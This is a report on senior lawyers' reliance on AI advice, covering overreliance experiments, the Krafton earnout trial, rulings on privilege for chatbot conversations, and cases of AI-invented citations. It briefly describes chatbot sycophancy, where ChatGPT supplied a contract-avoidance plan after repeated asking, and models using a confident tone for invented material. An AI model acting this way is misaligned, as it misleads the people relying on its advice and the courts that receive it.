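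One-sided work can also reach the board by accident. For example, a lawyer might ask a chatbot in June for the strongest defence to the manager's claim, and in September a colleague might return to the same conversation and ask for a one-page summary for the directors. Cho and colleagues warn against letting an assumed role carry over silently from one task to the next, because even a small bias can grow as one document is used to produce another. If nobody labels the June memo as advocacy, the directors may read the company's best argument as an estimate of its chances.

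## Do experienced decision-makers rely on AI advice too much?

Directors who read a one-sided memo may not know what it leaves out. A general counsel with thirty years in practice should notice more, but may also be quicker to dismiss correct advice from an AI tool. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour rather than an attitude toward the tool. On this view, a lawyer who distrusts chatbots but copies a settlement figure from one has still relied on it.

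### Bad advice, silence and first drafts

An AI tool can mislead a lawyer in at least three ways, and each takes different evidence to prove. The table illustrates them with the $20 million lawsuit, in which the supplier offers to settle for $9 million.

| What goes wrong | How it might happen | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The lawyer follows wrong advice | The chatbot misreads a clause that caps damages, and the lawyer repeats the mistake | People who get a wrong answer do worse than people who get none |
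| The lawyer misses what the tool did not flag | The chatbot lists five risks of a trial, and the lawyer never looks for a sixth | People who get an incomplete list find fewer of the missing risks than people who get no list |
| The lawyer anchors on the first draft | The chatbot values the claim at $12 million, and the lawyer rejects its reasoning but ends up at $11 million | People who first see a high figure end up higher than people who first see a low one, though both figures are arbitrary |

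All of these tests need a comparison group. A high rate of agreement with a tool proves little, because many people would have reached the same answer alone.

### Executives and the price of Nvidia

In the Harvard Business Review article *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) describe one of the few experiments on senior people, which tested share-price forecasts rather than legal decisions. About 300 managers and executives looked at a recent chart of Nvidia's share price, and each privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterwards, everyone made a second forecast.

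*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that executives who used ChatGPT raised their stock price forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to their peers lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the peer groups' forecasts had improved. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence.

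The accuracy result depends heavily on what Nvidia's share price did next, because a rise makes optimistic forecasts look better. One share over one month can't show whether optimistic advice is more often right or wrong. The decimals are also a weak measure of confidence, since people may have copied them from the chatbot. The difference in optimism is more reliable because it does not depend on the later price.

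Independent evidence indicates that the advice itself was skewed. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models expect recent trends to continue, although the returns on individual shares tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic, and their stated ranges were too narrow. The executives used a version of ChatGPT without live market data. Newer chatbots can look up that data, but Chen and colleagues found the tendency to extend trends hard to remove. A managing partner who gives a chatbot three years of a lateral candidate's rising billings is asking for a similar kind of forecast.

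The experiment can't show how much of the difference between the groups came from harm done by ChatGPT and how much from the benefit of discussion, because participants either used ChatGPT alone or talked with colleagues without it. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that executives in a group moderated their views partly to avoid looking naive. A general counsel who asks a chatbot what a claim is worth, instead of calling two colleagues, loses that check even if the chatbot's answer is good.

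### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about the result. For example, a lawyer who has a chatbot add up the damages and then questions the total is offloading, while a lawyer who asks it what the case is worth and simply writes down the answer is surrendering.

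Three experiments used puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants answered seven such questions, and most could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a model OpenAI has since replaced. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

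In the first experiment, 238 people could use the chatbot and 121 could not. Those with access opened it on just over half of the questions. They then followed its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. In the third experiment, which had 450 participants, some were offered money for each correct answer and told immediately whether they had got it right. The table gives the share of correct answers.

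| Condition | No chatbot | Chatbot gives right answers | Chatbot gives wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because more than half of the people without a chatbot also got the questions wrong, often presumably by giving the same tempting answer. The fairer measure is the drop in correct answers from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 percentage points. If the chatbot's wrong answers affected only the people who opened it, the drop on those questions was about 27 points, which is still large.

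Relying on the chatbot could nevertheless be worthwhile. If it is right a share *a* of the time, people with access break even when

71.0*a* + 31.5(1 − *a*) = 45.8

This gives *a* = 36%, so on these puzzles a chatbot that was right more than about a third of the time would have improved the average score, even with all the uncritical copying. But people who would be right 80% of the time alone would drop to 70% if they copied every answer from a chatbot that was right 70% of the time. Copying is therefore riskiest for people who are already good at the task, and many senior lawyers are very good at their own specialism.

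In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to receive more wrong answers from it. A lawyer who feels surer after consulting a chatbot should not treat that feeling as evidence that the answer is right.

Time pressure made wrong advice more harmful. In the second experiment, with 485 people, some had only 30 seconds for each question. Among participants who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy on questions with wrong advice was 20% without a time limit and 12% with one. Right advice helped them in both conditions, so a good tool may still help a rushed lawyer.

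Shaw and Nave conclude that rewards and feedback reduce surrender but do not remove it. People given both rejected wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for people given neither. The table suggests a less encouraging reading, because rewards and feedback raised scores in every column but helped people working without the chatbot most. Compared with unaided people in the same condition, people given wrong advice scored about 12 points lower without rewards and feedback and about 19 points lower with them. The unaided figures are rough because they come from one question per person, but they give no sign that rewards and feedback made bad advice less harmful. General counsel also rarely get feedback as quick or clear as the participants did.

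*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* is a preprint whose participants, drawn from a university laboratory's pool and an online panel, solved short puzzles. They may also have had good reason to trust a chatbot that normally gets such puzzles right. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a system with a better record can be the best choice. A senior lawyer has more time and more at stake, but the chatbot's record on the lawyer's question is unknown.

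### Does expertise protect?

In *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, Requarth (2026) describes a senior neuroscientist who asks AI for feedback on her grant proposals. She told him she isn't worried about its influence because her "mind is active". Her confidence is hard to test, since she can't compare the finished proposal with the one she would have written alone. Similarly, a general counsel who has read a chatbot's memo can't compare their judgment with the one they would have reached without it.

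Across Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who scored higher on a short reasoning test, or who enjoyed demanding thinking, were less likely to follow wrong AI answers. These traits are close to ability, but they don't measure professional expertise. People whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had about four times the odds of following a wrong answer instead of correcting it. A sharp lawyer who has come to trust a tool after a year of good contract summaries could therefore be more likely to follow its mistakes than a mediocre lawyer who distrusts it.

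*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) compares non-experts judging art with people doing a professional dermatology task. Misleading AI advice lowered the share of correct decisions from 51% to 34% in art and from 51% to 44% in dermatology.

| | Art, non-experts | Dermatology, professional task |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first, and kept the answer against wrong advice | 67% | 85% |
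| Wrong at first, and switched to the right answer on good advice | 31% | 10% |

The dermatology group resisted bad advice better but also failed to benefit from most of the good advice. The groups also did different tasks, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. In the art task, the people who best resisted misleading advice also did worse when the advice was correct. They seem to have resisted advice in general rather than been especially good at spotting errors.

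*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier studies that fit this pattern, in which experts tended to discount even superior recommendations while novices followed poor ones. Experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially when it contradicted their first diagnosis, and those who ignored it were more likely to misdiagnose.

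Senior lawyers are also experts in only some areas of law. A general counsel who spent twenty years on mergers may ask a chatbot about an employment claim in Brazil, and on that question she is closer to the people judging art. Zana Buçinca, who studies how people work with AI, told TIME (2026) that we assume people have the expertise to tell whether AI is right, even as its shortcuts remove the effort that builds expertise. Established skills may fade too. Shaw and Nave cite research suggesting that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI during colonoscopies can perform worse when they work without it.

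Law firm leaders mostly worry about their juniors. For a report by Positive Group, a behavioural consultancy, 16 senior leaders at commercial firms in six countries gave interviews in September and October 2025. According to IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI*, the report finds that dependence on machines is impairing professional judgment, particularly among junior lawyers. Ben Allgrove of Baker McKenzie said that firms should treat AI like a junior lawyer, by checking and questioning its work. These are experienced people's opinions, and 16 interviews can't show whether anyone's judgment has declined. Positive Group may also have a commercial interest in its recommendation to retrain lawyers' mental habits, since behavioural consultancies sell similar services.

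The leaders' attention to juniors is understandable but may be misplaced. Somebody usually reviews an associate's memo, but when a managing partner privately asks an AI tool about a merger, there may be nobody to check the answer.

### Judges who override the score

The best evidence against widespread overreliance comes from criminal courts, where judges have worked with algorithmic advice for years. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on tools that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. Most are simple formulas, such as the Public Safety Assessment, a common American tool that combines nine factors into a score. The judge still decides whether to release the defendant.

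The first randomised field trial of a risk-assessment tool for judges covered 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the tool's score and recommendation followed the recommendation 70% of the time. But error rates did not differ significantly between decisions made with and without the tool, either for releasing people who reoffended or for being too strict with people who would not have. Other studies found that judges often override such recommendations. In Virginia, the tool's influence on sentencing fell over time, which suggests that judges were not growing dependent on it.

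Laboratory studies have found similar results. In one, people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. A combined analysis of 22 observational studies found small reductions in jailing and reoffending after courts adopted risk scores, but more than half of those studies had serious weaknesses. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the tools have had "at most modest effects" and that the evidence does not suggest overreliance.

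That conclusion is fair for these tools, though the null result has several possible explanations. Judges may have ignored the score or already agreed with it. The score may also have improved some decisions and worsened others, leaving the totals unchanged. It also provided limited information. When comparing a defendant who goes on to offend or miss court with one who does not, tools of this kind typically rank the first as riskier 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One analysis of bail decisions found that the Public Safety Assessment made more mistakes about reoffending than the judges did. Judges who give such advice little weight are probably using it sensibly.

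Overriding a tool can be a skill. In a study of 62 judges, those who did better than the algorithm were less likely to release defendants whose case files showed aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct. Similarly, a general counsel has good reason to overrule a chatbot if she knows the key witness has changed his story, but not if the opposing lawyer was once rude to her.

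### From a score to an argument

Judges' independence from risk scores may not carry over to chatbots. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left out tools that write documents, and almost everything they reviewed predates the use of such tools in court. A risk score is a number or category without supporting argument. A chatbot's memo discusses the facts, cites authority and recommends a course of action, so it can replace more of the lawyer's own thinking.

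Ibrahim and colleagues argue that polished prose makes overreliance more likely. Language models imitate the signs of expertise, such as citations, orderly structure and a confident tone, and they use the same tone for invented material. Users may mistake good style for reliable content. A numerical risk score given to a judge lacks these signs of expertise.

How lawyers get the advice also matters. Judges are given a score whether they want it or not, and it covers only one of the things they must weigh. A general counsel chooses to consult a chatbot, often because she is unsure, and she can ask it the whole question and supply the facts herself. If she has typed in everything she knows, she has fewer obvious reasons to disagree with the answer than a judge who overrides a score because she has noticed something the formula didn't take into account.

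A 1975 study suggests that judges lean heavily on some advice. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe it, the judges said they weighed many factors when setting bail but appeared to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. The prosecutor was a familiar professional who had read the file. A chatbot that has processed the whole file and writes like a lawyer may seem more like that prosecutor than like a formula. The Pakistani judges who used JudgeGPT sometimes asked it to assess the outcome of a case.

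An expert can check the reasoning in a written argument, which a bare score doesn't provide. A litigator may quickly see that a memo relies on a case from the wrong court, but can't check a "60%" in the same way. This favours experts working in their own field. None of the research on judges tested this by giving the same people a bare number for some cases and a reasoned memo for others.

### What the first draft does

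There is stronger evidence that legal professionals are prone to anchoring than that they anchor on AI advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments on anchoring in judges and jurors, including one by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack in 2006 on how irrelevant numbers influence experts' sentencing decisions. Research on real sentences also found signs of anchoring, using cases in which officials had miscalculated the recommended range. If irrelevant or mistaken numbers can influence a sentence, an AI tool's settlement figure, backed by two pages of reasons, could well influence a general counsel.

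A lawyer who started at $6 million might be right to move towards a chatbot's figure of $9 million, which, unlike an arbitrary number, may contain information. To isolate anchoring, researchers would have to give similar lawyers different first figures for the same claim, with equally good reasons, and measure how far apart their final valuations remained. The executive experiment did not do this, and its participants had all written down a forecast before they saw ChatGPT's answer, which may have limited the answer's influence.

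A first draft can also determine which issues the lawyer considers. If the chatbot's memo on the $20 million claim has sections on liability, damages and costs, the lawyer may improve all three and never add one on whether the supplier can survive two years of litigation. Research on chatbots has tested the effect of such omissions even less than it has tested anchoring. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave right or wrong answers to questions that participants already had in front of them, so the study did not test what happens when a chatbot leaves out a question that the participant needs to ask.

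### Rejecting good advice

Ignoring a tool can do as much harm as following it blindly. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss a simulation based on New York bail cases, in which a well-calibrated algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% or jailing by up to 41.9%, compared with the judges' own decisions. The judges were too lenient with high-risk defendants facing minor charges and too strict with low-risk defendants facing serious ones. These estimates assume that courts would have followed the algorithm, and no court has tested them.

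Litigators tend to be overconfident about the cases they expect to win and may reject good forecasts too. If a lawyer dismisses an accurate but more pessimistic forecast and persuades the company to refuse a fair settlement offer, nobody will call the loss an AI failure, so it will probably never appear in a report on AI risk.

People can also make good AI output worse by trying to improve it. In a 2023 experiment by the consulting firm BCG, about 90% of participants did better on a creative product task when they used GPT-4, and those who did not try to improve its output gained the most. On a business problem that GPT-4 handled badly, participants who used it did 23% worse than those who did not. How much participants should have trusted GPT-4 therefore depended on the task, and the polish of its answers was a poor guide to how good they were.

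### What remains unmeasured for senior lawyers

No experiment described here tested whether general counsel or managing partners rely correctly on legal advice from a chatbot. The executives were senior but forecast a share price, the judges were legal experts but saw scores, and Shaw and Nave's participants saw fluent explanations but solved puzzles. Combining the results requires guessing how seniority, legal training and persuasive text interact.

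The same person could be too certain of her own side's case and too deferential to AI advice on other matters. A general counsel might dismiss a sound forecast about her own lawsuit, then accept a mistaken account of Brazilian employment law. An average rate of reliance would hide both errors. A useful trial would therefore give each lawyer disputes inside and outside her specialism, with AI advice that is right in some disputes and wrong in others. It would compare her decisions with those of similar lawyers who had no AI tool. Some of the advice would need to omit a serious risk without stating anything false.

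The trial would also have to let lawyers decide when to consult the tool, take a few days to consider its answer and speak to colleagues. Those conditions could reduce overreliance considerably, or they could let one bad answer spread through a whole leadership team.

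## Who answers for the decision, and can the AI conversation be used as evidence?

Experiments on AI advice don't cover real decisions by leadership teams, but a trial in Delaware examined one. Krafton, a South Korean video game company, followed a chatbot's plan for avoiding a payment of up to $250 million, and the plan became evidence against it. The court held Krafton responsible, as it would have if a consultant had written the plan.

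### The Krafton earnout

In 2021 Krafton paid $500 million for Unknown Worlds, the studio that makes the Subnautica games, and promised an earnout, a further payment that depends on later results. According to the judge in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026), Krafton owed nothing more until the studio's revenue over its best four consecutive quarters passed $69.8 million. It then owed $3.12 for each additional dollar of revenue, up to a total payment of $250 million, which it would owe at revenue of about $150 million.

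Between those two revenue figures, each extra dollar of sales cost Krafton more than it brought in. An expert witness told the court that this gave Krafton a reason to delay the studio's games. The sellers had protected themselves with a clause that kept the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control of operations, including launch dates, as long as any one of them worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious wrongdoing, such as fraud or intentional dishonesty.

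In May 2025 Krafton's finance team forecast that releasing Subnautica 2 that August would lead to an earnout of $191.8 million. In its analysis, Krafton valued the studio at about $93.5 million. Changhan Kim, Krafton's chief executive, had led the purchase of the studio and feared looking like a "pushover".

On 2 June, Maria Park, the head of corporate development, warned Kim that dismissing the three for cause would probably not cancel the earnout and could lead to a lawsuit. The payment depended on revenue and would fall by only about $3 million even if one of the three resigned. *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, a law firm memorandum on the case by Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, credits this warning to Krafton's legal team, but the judgment attributes it to Park.

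Kim then asked ChatGPT, which also told him that the earnout would be "difficult to cancel". At its suggestion, he set up a task force, Project X, to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. He also asked what to do if there was no deal, and the chatbot wrote a strategy, most of which Krafton followed over the next month.

| What ChatGPT suggested | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Present the dispute as a matter of quality and fans' trust | Posted a message on the studio's websites, which falsely said the founders were considering an invitation to lead the new game |
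| Lock down the rights to publish on Steam, the online games shop | Took control of the studio's Steam account, so that it could not release the game |
| Prepare materials for a legal defence | Had its Legal Department write to the founders demanding that they return to their old roles, and collected evidence of one founder's film projects |

On 27 June Krafton's head of strategy told Kim that a takeover might be easier than negotiating, and Kim replied, "Set a date." Four days later Krafton dismissed all three executives. The only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early.

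Krafton had dropped that reason by trial. It argued instead that the founders had secretly gone into semi-retirement and that all three executives had downloaded large amounts of company data. Will found these explanations pretextual. Krafton had long known about the founders' reduced roles and accepted them, and the executives had copied the data to protect the studio's work during the takeover.

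Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation about how hard the earnout would be to cancel. The court still learned of ChatGPT's answer because Kim had described it to Park in a Slack message. He had also sent the no-deal strategy to a colleague.

In March 2026 Will ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill with full control of the studio, including the launch. She did not reinstate the other two, the founders, because restoring one of the three was enough to satisfy the contract. She also extended the earnout period by 258 days, the time Gill had been out of his job, moving the deadline from the end of 2025 to 15 September 2026. The sellers kept an option to extend it by another six months.

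Subnautica 2 went on sale unfinished in May 2026 and sold over four million copies, according to *Krafton agrees to pay bonuses to Subnautica 2 devs* (PCGamesN, 2026). *Messy Subnautica 2 saga ends with Unknown Worlds CEO departing again* (Holt, 2026) reports that the two sides settled by 1 July and that Gill left again. Every studio employee will receive a bonus, and Gill said the team would get significantly more than under the 2021 deal. Krafton has not disclosed the terms, according to *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의* (문, 2026). The settlement ended the lawsuit, so the court will not rule on damages, and outsiders can't work out what the plan cost.

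### What the case shows about lawyers

Kim, the chief executive, turned to a chatbot after an unwelcome warning, but avoiding his lawyers only partly explains how he got into trouble. He had brought in the Legal Department by the end of May, and he asked Park to contact it again after ChatGPT gave a discouraging answer. The department later wrote the letter to the founders.

The case can't show whether the same plan would have persuaded a general counsel. An experienced deal lawyer might have seen at once that the control clause existed to prevent such a plan. As far as the judgment shows, the chatbot didn't invent any law. Its first answer was sound, but Kim kept asking until he had a plan that suited his aim. Sycophancy in language models makes this pattern more likely.

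An executive may ask a lawyer for a letter that is one step in a chatbot's plan. A general counsel who drafts it without seeing the rest of the plan could help the company break a contract, so it helps to ask what the letter is for and where the idea came from.

A lawyer's prompts can look as bad as Kim's. In the earlier example of the dismissed sales manager, suppose the company's counsel had asked a chatbot, "What reasons can we give for dismissing her that don't mention her complaint?" Counsel may have meant to find out whether the company had a lawful reason, but a jury could see the question as an attempt to hide retaliation.

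### When an AI conversation is protected

Two American doctrines could keep that prompt out of court. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between client and lawyer made to seek or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material prepared because of a current or expected lawsuit. On 10 February 2026, two federal judges issued opposite rulings on AI conversations.

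Prosecutors in New York had charged Bradley Heppner, an executive, with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning that he was a target of the investigation, he used a consumer version of Anthropic's Claude to write reports on his possible defence. His lawyers had not told him to, but he later gave them the reports. FBI agents seized about 31 of these documents when they searched his home.

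In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Rakoff (2026) held that prosecutors could read Heppner's conversations with Claude. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim of attorney-client privilege. The conversations were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Rakoff considered it a closer question whether Heppner was seeking legal advice, but noted that Claude disclaims giving it. He also rejected work-product protection, because Heppner's lawyers had not asked for the reports he prepared with Claude and the reports did not reflect their strategy.

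Rakoff also held that giving the reports to a lawyer afterwards did not make them privileged. Heppner said he had typed in information from his lawyers, and Rakoff held that this waived any privilege in that information. An executive who pastes the general counsel's memo into a personal chatbot account and asks for a second opinion may therefore expose both the memo and the conversation to disclosure.

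In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), in the Eastern District of Michigan, Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco and its co-defendant without a lawyer. The companies demanded everything about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit, and Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused. The federal rule for civil cases protects material that a party prepares for litigation, even if no lawyer is involved. Patti called chatbots "tools, not persons" and found that Warner had not given up this protection by using ChatGPT, because a party loses it only by disclosing the material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one.

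The rulings differ partly because of the law on waiver. Sharing a communication with almost any outsider can end attorney-client privilege, whereas work-product protection is harder to lose. But the judges also disagreed about whether a party's own preparation counts as work product. Rakoff considered an earlier New York decision that held it does, but declined to follow it.

Neither ruling binds other courts, and the Michigan one carries less weight because Patti had already rejected the companies' request for missing the deadline. A company that doesn't yet know where it will be sued should plan for the stricter view.

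Rakoff's reasoning on confidentiality is open to challenge. Many email and document-storage companies also reserve the right to hand data to the authorities, yet lawyers use them without losing privilege. He answers that documents in a cloud word processor are not automatically privileged either. That is true, but it doesn't explain why typing privileged information into a chatbot should destroy the privilege when storing it online does not.

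### Who is asking, and with which tool

Unlike those two rulings, an earlier one, *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), involved lawyers' own prompts. A federal judge in California treated prompts the lawyers had written while preparing a lawsuit as work product, because they revealed the lawyers' thinking. The table applies the three rulings to situations that arise in companies. Its entries for company tools are inferences, since none of the rulings involved one.

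| Who asks, and how | Attorney-client privilege | Work-product protection |
|---|---|---|
| An executive alone, on a consumer account | No, under *Heppner* | No under *Heppner*, though *Warner* protected a litigant who had no lawyer |
| An executive alone, on a company licence | Probably not, because no lawyer is involved | Depends on the court, as above |
| An executive, on a lawyer's instructions | Arguable, if the tool is confidential | Stronger, if a lawsuit is expected |
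| A lawyer preparing for litigation | Likely, if the tool is confidential | Yes, under *Tremblay* |
| A general counsel with a mainly business question | Weak on any tool | Only if the question arises because of expected litigation |

Law firms quickly pointed out the limits of *Heppner*. Proskauer's *SDNY Addresses Privilege and Work Product Implications* (2026) stresses that the case concerned a consumer tool, and Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) rejects the idea that using AI on a legal matter always waives privilege. Both firms advise companies that want to use these tools, but their reading fits the judgment.

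A company licence usually solves only part of the problem. The contract may stop the vendor from training on the company's data and restrict who sees it, which helps to show that the conversation was confidential, but the tool is still not a lawyer. A chief executive who uses the company's licence to plan a dismissal without telling the legal department has much the same difficulty as Heppner.

A lawyer's instruction to use an AI tool may do more to support a claim of privilege. Rakoff wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it "might arguably" have worked like an expert assisting them, and privilege can cover communications with such an expert. He did not have to decide the point. A general counsel who wants to rely on this argument should give the instruction in writing before the executive starts using the tool.

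The tools also blur the distinction between legal and business advice. A general counsel may well ask in one conversation whether a clause caps the company's damages and whether settling would look weak to its other distributors. American courts generally ask whether legal advice was the main purpose of a communication, so separate conversations would make the legal part easier to protect from disclosure.

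Work-product protection depends on timing. The Eastern District of Michigan also protected two internal investigation reports, one by a company's compliance counsel and one by its compliance investigator, because both were prepared in anticipation of litigation rather than in the ordinary course of business. Before anyone expects a lawsuit, a general counsel may ask an AI tool whether to open an investigation. Work-product protection may not yet apply, which leaves attorney-client privilege as the main defence.

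The *Krafton* judgment adds little to this law. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* explains that Kim's conversations were not privileged because no lawyer was involved. Dhanawade and colleagues write, more cautiously, that the opinion sets no new legal standard for AI. They advise companies to treat such conversations like any other unprivileged communication and to apply a retention policy. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it must stop deleting relevant records, including chats.

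Asking a chatbot for the other side's best case is a sensible way to test a decision, but it creates a document in which the company's own lawyer appears to argue that the company is in the wrong. An opponent who obtains it will quote the argument and leave out the reason for asking. Such tests are still worth running, but this risk is a good reason to run them through counsel on a confidential tool.

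### England and the European Union

Heppner might have had a stronger claim to privilege over his reports under English law. Litigation privilege in England covers confidential communications and documents whose dominant purpose is a lawsuit that is under way or reasonably in prospect, and a client can create them without a lawyer's instructions. Heppner would still have had to show that his conversations with a consumer chatbot were confidential.

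English law can also be stricter on settlements. In *WH Holding v E20 Stadium* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that litigation privilege did not cover emails in which board members discussed a commercial proposal for settling a dispute, because the privilege protects only communications made to obtain information or advice for the litigation. Directors who use a chatbot to weigh the business case for settling could face the same objection.

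The European Court of Justice held in *Akzo Nobel* (2010) that privilege in European Commission competition investigations does not cover a company's communications with its own employed lawyers. If a general counsel's emails to the chief executive are unprotected, the chatbot conversation behind them is unlikely to be protected either. Companies that expect such an investigation therefore have a strong reason to use outside lawyers for the legal work.

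### A lawyer's professional duties

A lawyer who relies on a chatbot also answers to a professional regulator. In July 2024 the American Bar Association published Formal Opinion 512, which applies its existing model rules to generative AI. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own rules, but state bars have taken similar positions, including Texas in its Opinion 705 of February 2025.

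Under Opinion 512, a competent lawyer must reasonably understand what a tool can and can't do. The lawyer must also check its output, and the amount of checking required depends on the tool and the task. A quick look may be enough for a list of ideas to discuss with colleagues, but a statement of law on which the company will base a settlement needs a much more thorough check.

The duty of confidentiality limits what a lawyer can enter into an AI tool. Before entering a client's information into a tool that learns from its users, the lawyer needs the client's informed consent, and a general clause in the engagement letter is not enough. The duty is broader than privilege and covers nearly everything the lawyer learns while representing the client, including facts that a court could order the client to reveal.

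The opinion's guidance on communication bears most directly on decisions. Lawyers must consult the client when an AI tool's output will influence a significant decision in the case, such as when they use the tool to evaluate likely litigation outcomes. An outside lawyer who bases a settlement recommendation partly on a chatbot's estimate should therefore tell the client. For a general counsel, the same principle suggests telling whoever approves the settlement that the tool influenced the advice.

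To meet their duty to supervise, managing partners and general counsel must set clear policies on AI and make sure staff are trained. The duty of candour to the court means lawyers must check their citations before filing and correct any false statement they have made.

In England and Wales, the High Court has placed responsibility on people in leadership roles, including managing partners. *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (June 2025) dealt with two cases in which lawyers had relied on authorities that did not exist. In one, the client had done the research with AI tools and the solicitor had used it without checking; 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court called for practical and effective measures from leaders and said that in future cases of this kind it would ask whether they had met that responsibility.

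### When senior review fails

Two American cases from 2025 show how invented citations can get past senior lawyers at large firms. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a lawyer at Butler Snow drafted motions in a prison case. A partner who reviewed the drafts added citations from ChatGPT without checking them, contrary to the firm's policy. The first lawyer then filed the motions. The head of the practice group, whose name was also on them, had not checked the citations either.

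The judge publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not punish the firm, because she found that it had acted reasonably to prevent such misconduct. A written policy can therefore protect a firm without preventing the error. The senior lawyer added the false citations while reviewing the draft, a step usually meant to catch such errors. The drafter had little reason to recheck a partner's additions, and the practice head trusted both of them.

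In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to prepare an outline and sent it to colleagues at K&L Gates, who used it in a brief without knowing that AI had been involved. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The retired judge handling the dispute wrote that the brief had nearly persuaded him before he looked for the cases. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

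In both cases, several qualified lawyers handled the document and each relied on someone else to check it. Another senior signature would not have helped unless the signer had opened the sources. Settlement recommendations go through similar chains, from associate to partner to general counsel to board, and no opposing lawyer checks them.

### Does the EU AI Act apply?

Apart from outright bans, the European Union's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The high-risk category for the administration of justice covers tools intended to help judges, or people acting on their behalf, research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. It also covers tools intended for similar use in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. It does not cover a general counsel or other lawyer who uses a chatbot to advise a company.

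Other categories can still cover decisions that senior lawyers make. The Act also lists systems intended for recruiting people or for decisions on promoting and dismissing them. A managing partner who uses AI software to screen lateral candidates may be using a high-risk system, and so may a company whose software recommends which employees to dismiss. Legal advice on whether a dismissal is lawful falls outside this category, even when it concerns a dismissal the software recommended.

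## How can a lawyer consult an AI tool without giving up independent judgment?

A lawyer remains responsible for advice that an AI tool helped to shape, so they need a way to use the tool while still being able to disagree with it. The table lists five practices that could help. The evidence for them is uneven, and none of it comes from general counsel or managing partners using AI.

| Practice | Error it targets | Closest evidence |
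|---|---|---|
| Write down a view and a probability before consulting the tool | Anchoring and overreliance | Online workers, laypeople judging guilt, and 19 veterinary radiologists |
| Put the question neutrally, then from each side | Framing and sycophancy | Simulated conversations about medical cases |
| Ask for the strongest contrary case and the missing facts | One-sided answers and omissions | Litigators who listed their own reasons for failing, without AI |
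| Check claims against quoted sources | False statements | 66 law students reviewing debt cases |
| Ask a colleague who has not seen the AI's answer | Errors that spread from one reader to the next | No direct test |

### Writing down a view first

Before opening the tool, the lawyer writes down a recommendation, a probability and the fact most likely to change them. For the $20 million lawsuit, the lawyer might write, "We should fight. We have a 70% chance of winning. I would settle if the judge admits the accountant's report." This takes about five minutes and lets the lawyer compare the AI's answer with their own earlier judgment.

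Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar methods on 199 online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals and had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrate so that they could replace it. A simulated AI offered advice that was right 75% of the time. Some workers saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button. Psychologists call such obstacles cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick acceptance.

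Among workers who saw the AI's advice immediately, 64% followed it when it was wrong, compared with 48% of those who faced an obstacle, such as having to answer first or wait 30 seconds. The obstacles also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But workers without AI got 49% right on the same questions, so the obstacles restored less than half of the lost accuracy. Answering first did not clearly work better than waiting.

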